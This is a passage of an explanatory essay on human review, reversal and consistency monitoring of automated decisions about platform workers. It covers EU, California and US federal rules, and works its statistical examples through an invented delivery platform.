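Uber also said that few drivers were affected, because it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and other grounds, including the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which probably reached many more people. The small number also weakens Uber's position, because a person could have reviewed all 126 cases in 63 hours at half an hour each.

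The fine depends more on Uber's size than on the number of drivers. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 revenue of roughly €44.5 billion, a little under half the GDPR's maximum. None of it goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.IO's founder told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

No court has yet given a final ruling on the fine. Uber is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines that arose from the same French complaint, €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge. The decision came six years after the complaint, so any deterrent effect will be on what platforms do next.

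The news site IO+, in *Uber fined €825M* (2026), expects courts to look to Uber's appeal for guidance on how to distinguish flagging a case for a human to decide from having a human rubber-stamp an automated decision. The appeal may offer little guidance, because the CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", and a court can uphold or reject that finding without deciding how much intervention would have been enough. The Amsterdam rulings remain the better guide for a platform that has a reviewer and wants to know whether the review counts as human intervention.

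### A human decision as a duty

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, and any other decision of "equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also covers short suspensions, such as locking a courier out for two days.

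On the invented platform, the program could still compute the score and put the courier's name on a list, but it could no longer close the account. If nobody looked at the list over a weekend, the accounts on it would stay open until Monday. A delay would therefore favour the courier, whereas a delay in an appeal favours the platform.

However, Article 10(5) doesn't specify what skills or authority the human must have. Another paragraph of Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. A court could reasonably apply the same conditions to the person who closes accounts, but the text attaches them to oversight and evaluation, not to the decision. National laws could settle this by defining a decision "taken by a human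 being", but most countries have yet to pass such a law.

### California's two tiers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The law covers only discipline and termination, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed its broader predecessor, SB 7, in 2025. His objections, as quoted by HR Dive, included "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

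It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. It doesn't cover calculators, databases or spam filters, but it probably covers an attendance tracker that ranks employees.

An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision. According to National Law Review, that person may use material including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

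An employer that relied primarily on a system must also tell the employee so in a separate, plainly written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output, and must name a contact who can answer questions. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. These requirements don't give the employee an appeal, so the employee's protection depends on the human review that has already taken place.

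Legislators weakened that check as the bill progressed. An early version, according to a California Legislature analysis, required an independent investigation even when software only assisted a decision, and banned customer ratings as the only or main input. The Legislature's later analysis shows that the investigation was required only of employers who "primarily" relied on the system. The bill's summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show other cuts, including the loss of workers' right to sue.

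| | Earlier drafts | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers, including those whom a platform deactivates | Employees only |
| What triggers the human check | Software assists the decision (later: the employer primarily relies on it) | The employer primarily relies on the software |
| What the human must do | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data |
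| What data the worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Whether the worker can sue under the law | Yes, in some versions | No |

The change from investigating to corroborating matters most when the program applies a bad rule. If the courier from the tower block were an employee in Los Angeles, a reviewer could open the location trace, see the long stops that the program flagged, and confirm the output against "the data that was collected or used to produce" it, as the statute allows. The reviewer would learn about the lift only by going outside that data and telephoning the courier or a customer. Checking the same data can still expose a wrong fact, such as a trace that belongs to another person.

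California's law on automated dismissal does not protect self-employed app-based workers, who have most often been dismissed this way. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft defined an employer as anyone who controls the pay, hours or access to work of "any worker", which would have covered platforms. The final version protects only employees, and California treats most app-based drivers as contractors under Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020.

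The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. Employees have no right to sue under the law, though National Law Review expects some to try through a separate Californian statute that lets employees pursue labour code penalties on the state's behalf. A collective agreement can exempt an employer if it explicitly waives the law and meets certain other conditions.

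If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs $20, an employer that skips a review saves $20 and risks a $500 penalty. On those numbers alone, skipping saves money unless the state penalises more than one skipped review in 25. Punitive damages would raise the expected cost of skipping. The burden of proof also raises it, because once someone shows that an employer used a system in a dismissal, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the system.

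### A reviewer in name only

The weak point in all these rules is that a person can approve a penalty without examining the case. Suppose the invented platform keeps its threshold of 90 and hires a clerk who sees each courier's name and score and presses "confirm". At 30 seconds a case, the 400 cases take 3 hours and 20 minutes a month instead of 200 hours, and the platform still suspends all 100 honest couriers.

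The clerk's confirmation shouldn't help the platform under the GDPR, because an Amsterdam court that asked what the clerk knew and contributed would call it symbolic. But until somebody brings a case, the platform can tell couriers that a human decided. Couriers who believe this will also think they have lost their right to contest the decision under Article 22(3), so a token reviewer can take away an appeal without adding any real check.

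Article 10(5) of the directive is more vulnerable to rubber-stamping, because a clerk who only presses "confirm" is still a human being. In *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), Crowell & Moring warns employers that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the California statute. An employer there has a more promising defence in arguing that it never "primarily" relied on the score, only considered it alongside a manager's impression. The statute doesn't define the phrase, and Crowell & Moring expects it to be the main point of dispute in early cases.

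The clerk is easy to condemn, but it is harder to judge a trained employee who has five minutes per courier, can see the location trace, has the power to clear people and does so twice a month. The Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025, as PPC Land summarises it, says reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. An inspector cannot tell whether two reversals in 400 are too few without knowing how many of the 400 couriers were honest.

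Sometimes the record alone would show that a platform's reviewers were not examining cases. If 100 of the 400 suspended couriers were honest, a reviewer with only a one in ten chance of recognising each of them would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of confirming all 400 suspensions, or about 1 in 38,000. A month without a reversal would therefore be strong evidence that nobody was really checking. But a platform whose program made almost no mistakes could have the same record even if reviewers checked every case carefully. An inspector can distinguish between these explanations only by reinvestigating a sample of the cases, which takes time and access to the files.

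A law could require the reviewer to record what they looked at, for how long, and which fact other than the score supported the penalty. The law firm Crowell & Moring already advises California employers to document the reviewer's analysis and conclusions. A platform could still fill in such a form carelessly, but a false entry about a specific order is easier to disprove than a general assurance that a team looked at the case. Records don't guarantee that a conscientious reviewer will catch mistakes, because that depends on how people behave when a machine has already given its answer.

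A platform could also avoid human review by leaving a courier's account open but sending hardly any orders. The Amsterdam court treated ride assignment as an automated decision, which gives the courier some basis for a claim under the GDPR, and a court might accept that losing most of one's orders is of "equivalent detriment" under the directive. SB 947 would cover an employee whose hours were cut only if the cut counted as discipline. In each case, the worker would first have to notice that the software had caused the drop in work.

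## The case for decisions and systems that can be undone

Suppose a reviewer calls the customer in the tower block, hears about the broken lift and concludes that the courier is honest. If the reviewer can only send a recommendation to the fraud team, the courier's account stays closed until that team agrees. People who prioritize reversal think the value of a review depends on the power to act on it. They want someone to be able to revoke the decision and, if the program keeps making the same mistake, the program's authority to make such decisions.

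An opinion piece in IPS Journal calls for a named human to be responsible for every AI-assisted employment process, with the authority to change the outcome and to pause the system if a pattern of errors appears. Employers would also keep a record of corrections so that they can spot recurring faults.

People with the authority to overturn an AI decision may still be afraid to use it. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights mentions a patient who couldn't get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. A delivery platform's reviewers may be just as afraid to reinstate couriers if the company blames them for every one who later cheats.

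### Repairing one decision

The platform can easily reopen the courier's account after a two-week suspension, but it also owes about €1,000 in lost pay. That money may come too late for a courier who has had to borrow at a high rate.

The courier's ranking may need to be corrected as well. In 2020, according to IPS Journal, a labour court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory. Riders who cancelled a booked session too late could lose rank, and with it access to the best future slots, even if they had been ill or on strike. Restoring a rider's rank improves access to later slots, but other riders have already worked the ones the rider lost. The company can only compensate the rider for those, and it has to estimate which ones the rider would have had.

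Errors are harder to correct once they have left the company. The European Union's Platform Work Directive lets workers have their ratings and reviews sent directly to another platform. This helps couriers with good records switch platforms, but a copy sent before a correction still contains the error. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company to tell each recipient about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It doesn't require a recipient that has already rejected the courier to reconsider.

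Some hiring decisions can't be undone. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 40 applicants for one job, and the employer finds out after the new employee has started. Giving the job to one of the 40 would mean dismissing someone who did nothing wrong. At most one of the 40 would have been hired without the error, and nobody knows which. The employer can consider them all for the next vacancy or compensate them for a lost chance, but if their chances were equal, each lost at most one fortieth of what the job was worth.

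### Keeping the account open during an appeal

Delaying the penalty until the appeal is decided, which lawyers call a stay, would prevent much of this damage. IPS Journal calls for protecting workers from serious harm during a review. Article 11 of the directive doesn't require this, so a courier who wants a stay has to rely on national law or persuade the platform to grant one.

On the invented platform, each day of a stay saves an honest courier about €71 in pay or lets a cheat steal one €15 meal. Counting only this money, stays do more good than harm if more than about 17% of the people who get them are honest. If 20 honest couriers and 30 cheats appeal, 40% are honest, so stays are clearly worthwhile.

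But an automatic stay would give every cheat a reason to appeal, because filling in a form would let them keep working for two weeks. If all 300 cheats appeal and still only 20 honest couriers do, each day of the stay saves about €1,400 in honest couriers' pay and costs €4,500 in stolen meals. If the prospect of a stay also persuades all 100 honest couriers to appeal, they make up 25% of appellants and stays are worthwhile again. If each cheat took €100 a day, about 58% of the couriers with a stay would have to be honest for stays to be worthwhile.

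Some frauds also put people at risk. The directive's preamble describes account holders who rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or to minors. An automatic stay in such a case could allow a child to keep working.

A platform can avoid most of these problems by deciding on each stay separately. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each appeal on the day it arrives, and reopen the account unless the file contains evidence beyond the score. For 320 appeals a month, this would take about 27 hours. The platform could also attach conditions, such as a photograph at every door or an identity check before every shift. If it can't safely let a courier work, it can pay them during the review. Paying them protects honest couriers equally well, but it also gives each cheat €71 a day, nearly five times what a meal thief would have taken.

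### When an update goes wrong

A wrongful suspension may be one of hundreds with the same cause. Suppose that on 1 June the platform replaces version 7 of its program with version 8, which wrongly treats a lost phone signal as a sign that the courier has switched off location tracking. It therefore gives higher scores to couriers who deliver to basements and underground car parks. That day's run suspends 640 couriers instead of the usual 400. Ten days later, after an alarm or a series of similar appeals, a manager suspects the update.

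The manager could have reviewers override the program one courier at a time, but this would take weeks. It is quicker to pause the program, so that it can still compute scores but can't suspend anyone. A pause makes sense even before anyone has found the cause, because if the suspicion proves wrong, the platform has only gone a few days without catching cheats. Once the engineers have found the fault, they can go back to version 7. If that version is also too unreliable, the company can stop using the program.

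None of these steps reopens the accounts that version 8 has already closed. To find out which suspensions the update caused, the engineers run June's records through version 7 and compare the results. They need a working copy of version 7 and a log that records each courier's data as they stood on 1 June, the version that produced each score and the threshold in force. Later deliveries and corrections would change the scores if the engineers used today's data. If the program gives different answers to the same input, the engineers should also rerun version 8 to see how many couriers cross the threshold by chance.

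| Score on June's records | Couriers | What the platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above only under version 8 | 260 | Reopen the account, repay lost earnings and remove the fraud mark |
| 90 or above under both versions | 380 | Leave the case to the usual review and appeal |
| 90 or above only under version 7 | 20 | Investigate before taking any action |
| Below 90 under both, but higher under version 8 | 3,000 | Correct the score wherever else the platform uses it |

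Without the log, staff would have to go through all 640 files by hand. At half an hour each, this would take 320 hours, or about two months of one person's work.

The platform must also decide whether to check the 260 couriers before letting them back. Suppose 250 of them are honest. Checking all 260 takes 130 hours, and each day of waiting costs the honest couriers almost €18,000 in total. Reopening every account immediately lets the other ten steal €150 worth of meals a day. The platform should therefore reopen the accounts first and check them afterwards.

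Ten days' back pay is about €714 per courier, or €186,000 for the whole group. If only one in five appealed and the platform repaid only those couriers, it would pay about €37,000. The smaller bill would give it less reason to test the next update properly, which is an argument for making it find and repay every affected courier.

Staff then have to remove the fraud marks before the July run, notify any company that received them, and reopen appeals that reviewers rejected because of a version 8 score. The 3,000 couriers in the last row kept their accounts, but if the platform also uses the score to distribute orders, they may have lost income. They received no notice, so only a search of the records will find them.

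Going back to version 7 also brings back its mistakes. The 380 couriers whom both versions flagged include most of the 100 or so honest people whom the program suspends in an ordinary month, so a reviewer still needs to check those 380 cases after the platform has undone the update.

Version 7 may no longer be usable because its supplier has withdrawn it or the app now records data in a different format. The platform then needs people who can find cheats without it, for instance by reading customers' complaints and investigating couriers who receive several in a month. The White House's blueprint recommended that organisations maintain such a human fallback for as long as the automated system is in use. The fallback costs money even in months when nothing goes wrong, and a company that bought software to save on staff will be tempted to cut it. Staff also lose skills they don't use. If nobody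 at the company remembers how to investigate a courier, a manager who discovers a fault must choose between keeping the faulty program and having no check at all, and will probably leave the program running.

### The European duties to stop a system

Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must oversee their automated systems and, at least every two years, evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If this reveals a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have infringed a worker's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including modifying the system or discontinuing it "if appropriate".

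The last two words give the platform some choice of remedy, though a court or regulator could disagree with its choice. The two-year interval between evaluations is also long. A platform that made 100 wrongful suspensions a month, and looked closely only when an evaluation was due, would make 2,400 wrongful suspensions between evaluations.

Article 10(3) concerns future decisions, so the 260 couriers would have to rely on the duty to rectify in Article 11(3). Read literally, this duty doesn't depend on a request, so a platform that discovered the fault would have to correct every suspension that infringed someone's rights, including those of couriers who never appealed. However, the preamble to the European Union's directive describes the duty immediately after the right to request a review, so a platform could argue that it begins only when a worker asks. If the two-week limit runs from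 the suspension, the manager who became suspicious on day ten would have four days left.

Other articles help couriers discover a common fault themselves. Platforms must give workers a way to contact each other privately, and representatives can bring proceedings for several workers at once. Twenty couriers who find they all deliver to the same car park have much better evidence than any one of them would alone.

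The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers of high-risk systems must let the person overseeing a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Halting an industrial robot usually makes it safe, but halting a program that suspends workers' accounts leaves those workers locked out. A company would do well to decide in advance whether stopping the program also restores the accounts it recently suspended.

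The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires organisations that use such systems to suspend a system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules. This duty can apply earlier than the directive's because nobody has to establish first that a decision infringed someone's rights. But Article 26 doesn't require the employer to reopen past decisions.

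Article 26 requires employers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough to repair the June update, but not to cover a dispute like the one involving French Uber drivers, whose complaint led to a fine six years later. The article also doesn't require logs detailed enough to rerun a decision. Keeping more detailed logs for longer has a drawback for workers, because a courier's location data is also a record of that person's movements.

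Under Article 20, the maker (or "provider") of a high-risk system that breaks the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also lets the AI Office order the operators it supervises to comply by a deadline. If they miss it, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

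The duties on high-risk systems don't yet apply to employment. The amending regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Even then, the duties will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private company that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years if it makes no significant design changes. This gives companies a reason to buy early and put off major improvements.

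### The American federal memorandum

US federal agencies already have to switch off certain AI systems that lack safeguards. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave them a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or "safely discontinue" it. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to determine hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal in federal jobs.

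The minimum practices include testing before use, monitoring for later changes and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". Agencies must also have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until they fix it, and must stop using it altogether if they can't reduce the risk enough. Vought advises them to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on a single supplier, which would make it easier to return to an older system or switch to another.

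Under these rules, an agency must switch off a system that lacks a required safeguard, even if the system has harmed nobody. An inspector can check whether a safeguard is in place more easily than whether decisions infringed someone's rights. But the exceptions are fairly generous. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum binds only federal agencies and creates no rights for the public, so a worker can't sue under it.

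The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports replies from agencies the news site contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The State Department's inventory contained no information about an appeal process for two high-impact uses. Few of these systems make decisions about workers, but the replies show that agencies can withdraw AI when a rule requires it. Agencies also retire AI for other reasons. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by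 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 reported uses for 2025, of which agencies had retired roughly 9%.

Hiring tools may now fall outside the duty more easily. Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management (the government's human resources agency), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that AI for screening résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. If officials merely approve the output, the tool counts as high-impact. In either case, agencies must be able to audit each hiring action and must keep existing routes to reconsideration open.

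Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he points out that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still not count as high-impact. An agency that classifies its screening tool as not high-impact doesn't have to follow the memorandum's testing and monitoring rules, or switch the tool off if it fails to meet them.

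## The case for comparing similar cases over time

On the invented platform, a manager took ten days to suspect version 8, the faulty update of 1 June. Reviewers who read one file at a time might never have suspected it. A typical file from that day contains a score of 93, a threshold of 90 and a location trace with a 40-minute gap, but it doesn't show that version 7 would have given the same courier 85, or that hundreds of other couriers with gaps in their traces lost their accounts that day. The platform can learn both facts from its records of all 20,000 couriers, which is why some people would rely mainly on consistency monitoring.

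Appeals can also point to a common cause, but only if enough couriers appeal and somebody compares their files. Even then, the pattern may mislead. If a union helps its members at one car park fill in the form, most appeals will come from there even if the program treats every car park alike.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar argument about human judgement, using "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same problem. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, he explains that people can detect bias in an individual judgement but "cannot identify noise in a particular judgement". An employee with a poor rating can't tell from the rating alone whether another manager would have given a good one.

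The argument is strongest for faults that appear suddenly and affect many people. A perfect monitor that stopped the June update on its first day would have saved about 250 honest couriers from suspension, but it would not have helped the 1,200 whom the program wrongly suspends in an ordinary year, because the program makes those mistakes at the same rate every month.

### Treating like cases alike

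Philosophers have long held that justice requires treating like cases alike. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the modern version to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision, from 0 for no difference to 1. M is the decision system, and Mx is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for x. D measures how far apart two such sets are. If the only outcomes are suspension and no suspension, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of suspension. If two couriers are 0.05 apart and one has a 2% chance of suspension, the other's chance must not exceed 7%.

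A fixed threshold breaks this condition. Two couriers with almost identical records may score 89.9 and 90.1, and a threshold of 90 would suspend only the second. Dwork and colleagues avoid this jump by making the decision partly random, so that the chance of suspension rises gradually with the score, but few couriers would accept having their jobs depend on a lottery. A platform could get much of the benefit by applying the condition to the scores instead of the suspensions, and by having a person decide every case near the threshold.

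The condition doesn't require a system to be accurate. A system that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome satisfies it, so a platform could comply by suspending 2% of its couriers at random.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the definition of d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect that a regulator would usually impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. A platform that chose the measure alone could justify treating any two couriers differently by defining them as different.

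Dwork's condition compares different people under one system. To look for drift, a platform can instead compare the system's answers for one person's unchanged record in May and June. The record's distance from itself is zero, so the answers should match, apart from run-to-run noise, unless somebody decided to change the rules.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, objected that a ready-made measure of similarity may be unrealistic. They proposed a way to learn part of it from data, and they also devised a score for how consistently a system treats the people it has already judged:

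consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ | yₙ − (1/k) Σⱼ yⱼ |

N is the number of people, and yₙ is 1 if the system suspends person n and 0 if it doesn't. The inner sum covers the k people most similar to person n, called "nearest neighbours". The software package fairdo uses five neighbours by default. If the system suspends a courier but only one of the five most similar couriers, the gap between the first courier's outcome and the neighbours' average is |1 − 0.2| = 0.8. The formula averages these gaps over everybody and subtracts the result from 1, so a score close to 1 means that similar people get similar outcomes.

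On the invented platform, though, the score would be close to 1 however the program chose which couriers to suspend, because it suspends so few. If it picked its 400 couriers at random, the expected score would still be 1 − 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.96. It would be more useful to look only at the suspended couriers and measure what share of their neighbours the program also suspended. Random selection would give about 2%, and a consistent program should give a much higher figure.

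### Noise audits

*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularized a related method called the noise audit. Several people judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how far apart their answers are, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

*How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, describes an audit at an insurance company where underwriters priced the same fictional customers. The median difference was 55% between two underwriters and 43% between two claims adjusters. If two quotes average €1,000, a difference of 55% means that one underwriter asks for €725 and the other for €1,275. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements of this kind, the median answer was 10%.

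Much of this variation doesn't appear in averages. Passages quoted by Econlib attribute most noise to how particular judges respond to particular cases, rather than to some judges being stricter overall. Two of the platform's reviewers might each reinstate a quarter of the couriers who appeal, even though one tends to believe customers and the other couriers. Their reversal rates would match, but the outcome for many couriers would depend on who reviewed their file. The platform could detect this only by giving both reviewers the same files. Reviewing twenty files would take each reviewer ten hours.

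To audit a program that runs only once on each case, the platform needs a second decision on each case to compare with the first. It can get one by running the program again or by running a different version.

### Recording and matching decisions

A monitor needs the same detailed log that engineers used to undo the June update. The log has to include the 19,600 or so couriers whom the program leaves alone each month, since they provide the comparison. It should also record the program's output separately from what human reviewers did with it, because otherwise a stricter reviewer could look like a change in the software.

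A company that rents its model has to record which version answered each request, and this is easy to forget. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) put mock investment decisions to several language models in September 2025 and repeated the exercise a year later. Facchini had not stored the version names returned with the first round of answers and had to reconstruct them from old code and billing records, but one supplier's billing history no longer went back far enough. A saved file of the questions did prove that they had stayed the same.

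The next step is to decide which features make two cases similar. In an example about job applicants, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference between two applicants' years of experience by the largest difference in the data, which always gives a number between 0 and 1. If one courier makes 12 long stops per 100 deliveries, another makes 9, and the largest gap between any two couriers is 30, their distance on this feature is 3/30, or 0.1. Staff do the same for complaints, refunds and other features, then average the results, giving more weight to the features that matter more. These weights are judgements about fairness, and they can be hard to defend because nobody can say exactly how many customer complaints are equivalent to one missing photograph.

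The features used for matching also determine which faults the monitor can find. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) connects individual fairness with the policy of leaving a sensitive characteristic out of the decision. For example, if staff leave out nationality when matching, the monitor will compare couriers who differ only in nationality and show whether the program treats them differently.

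It is harder to decide whether to match couriers on long stops. A monitor that does will compare the courier from the tower block with others who serve tower blocks. The program suspends many of them too, so its decisions look consistent. If the monitor ignored long stops, it would match the same courier with people elsewhere who have equally few complaints and still have their accounts. This comparison between couriers could expose a bad rule that never changes, which comparisons between months usually miss.

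Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built software that makes such comparisons while a system is in use. It stores every past decision and checks each new one against them. If x and x′ are two people and z and z′ are their outcomes, it raises an alarm when

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and D(z, z′) > δ

An alarm means that two people differ by less than a limit ε, but their outcomes differ by more than a limit δ. A platform might choose 0.05 for ε and ten points of the fraud score for δ. Each alarm comes with a list of the earlier cases that conflict with the new one, for human experts to examine.

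The software needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so an employer could use it on a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret. On large models, it took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. At one second each, the platform's monthly run would take about five and a half hours. Gupta and colleagues found conflicts in all but a few of their tests, though training a model to be fair or robust made conflicts less common. With 20,000 couriers, some pairs will always fall on opposite sides of a limit, so it makes more sense to monitor the rate of conflicts than to send every one to a person.

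Matching can also compare one month with the next. For each courier in June, the monitor finds the five most similar couriers in May and calculates the share of them that the program suspended. It subtracts that share from the courier's June outcome (1 if suspended, 0 if not), then averages the differences over all couriers. Suppose the program suspended 3.2% of couriers in June and 2% of their May matches. The gap of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 240 suspensions that the couriers' records don't explain. If more couriers had been cheating in June, their matches would have been couriers who cheated in May, whom the program also suspended, so the gap would have been smaller.

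### Replaying a reference panel

A reference panel removes the need for matching, because the cases never change. The platform sets aside, say, 1,000 old records with the names removed. At intervals, it runs them through the program in a test mode that can't suspend anyone and compares the answers with those from the previous run. The original answers don't have to be right, because the panel measures change, not accuracy.

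If the records were chosen at random, the program would suspend only about 20 of 1,000 couriers, and most of the others would score too low for a small change to matter. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to change. They ran a language model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness added. On 5,604 questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark, but the rest contained more than 85% of the changes that two altered versions of the model produced. For the invented platform, following this recommendation means including many couriers with scores near 90.

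The panel should cover different kinds of work. A panel without couriers who deliver to basements would have missed the fault in version 8. Staff should not choose cases based on their results in the baseline run. If everyone on the panel scored just above 90 in that run, outcomes could later change only in the courier's favour, and ordinary noise would look like growing leniency. The supplier should not have access to the records, because it could adjust the model to give the expected answers on those particular cases.

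Before using the panel to test an update, the platform has to measure run-to-run noise by running the unchanged program several times. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, did this before testing four recruitment models for bias. They had each model score the same 572 CVs seven times and recorded how much each CV's score and rank moved, how often its label differed from its usual one, and how many candidates dropped out of the top five. They then added names and other demographic details. With one model, these additions changed the shortlists less than rerunning it did, so an auditor who had tested that model only once could easily have mistaken noise for discrimination.

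A model's answers can vary even after engineers switch off deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally the model's answer. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they reran a model or changed only the hardware and software running it.

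The platform should replay the panel before it installs an update, while it can still refuse the update. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the platform also needs to replay the panel regularly. Replaying 1,000 records a week would add about a fifth to the program's monthly load of 20,000 couriers.

### Setting the alarm

A panel can't reveal changes in the couriers' own behaviour or in the data from their phones, so the platform also has to watch its live decisions. Factories have used control charts for this kind of problem since the 1920s. Staff plot the share of suspensions each month and draw limits around the usual share p:

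p ± 3 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 2% and n at 20,000 couriers, the limits are about 1.7% and 2.3%, or 341 and 459 suspensions. June's total of 640 is far above the upper limit. A month with 440 suspensions would be within the limits, and if each courier's outcome is independent of the others, chance alone would produce at least that many in about one month in 40.

Narrower limits catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms, especially if the platform keeps many charts. Suppose it has 50 depots with 400 couriers each. With limits at two standard deviations, it could expect two or three false alarms a month. With limits at three, it could expect about two a year, but suspensions at a single depot could double from 8 to 16 without triggering an alarm.

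A control chart also treats every month separately, so it is slow to catch a small increase that persists. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 400 − 20)

Here xₜ is the number of suspensions in month t, 400 is the usual number, and S starts at zero. The allowance of 20 is half the increase the platform wants to catch, and it stops small random excesses from adding up. The platform might set the alarm at 50. One month with 440 suspensions raises S to 20, and a normal month after that brings it back to zero. Three months in a row with 440 suspensions raise S to 60 and trigger the alarm. The control chart would take about six months, on average, to react to the same increase.

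Banks often check credit scores with the population stability index, which compares the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

For each score band i, eᵢ is the share of people who used to fall in the band, aᵢ is the share who do now, and ln is the natural logarithm. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large change. The table applies the formula to hypothetical scores from before and after the June update.

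| Score | May | June | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 70% | 65% | 0.004 |
| 50–79 | 22% | 24% | 0.002 |
| 80–89 | 6% | 7.8% | 0.005 |
| 90–100 | 2% | 3.2% | 0.006 |

Suspensions have risen by 60%, but the index is about 0.016, which counts as little change under the usual rule. That rule suits a bank that cares about its customers as a whole, but it is too lax for a platform where all the harm falls on the top few per cent.

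The index is more useful when applied to the program's input data. If the share of couriers with long gaps in their location traces jumps after an app update, staff know to check the app before blaming the couriers or the model.

### One update, 1,000 cases

Suppose the platform runs its panel of 1,000 cases twice through the unchanged program, and 20 answers differ. Then it installs an update, and 50 answers differ from those before it. A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 helps to decide whether the update has shifted the program's decisions. It uses only the cases that changed:

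(b − c)²/(b + c)

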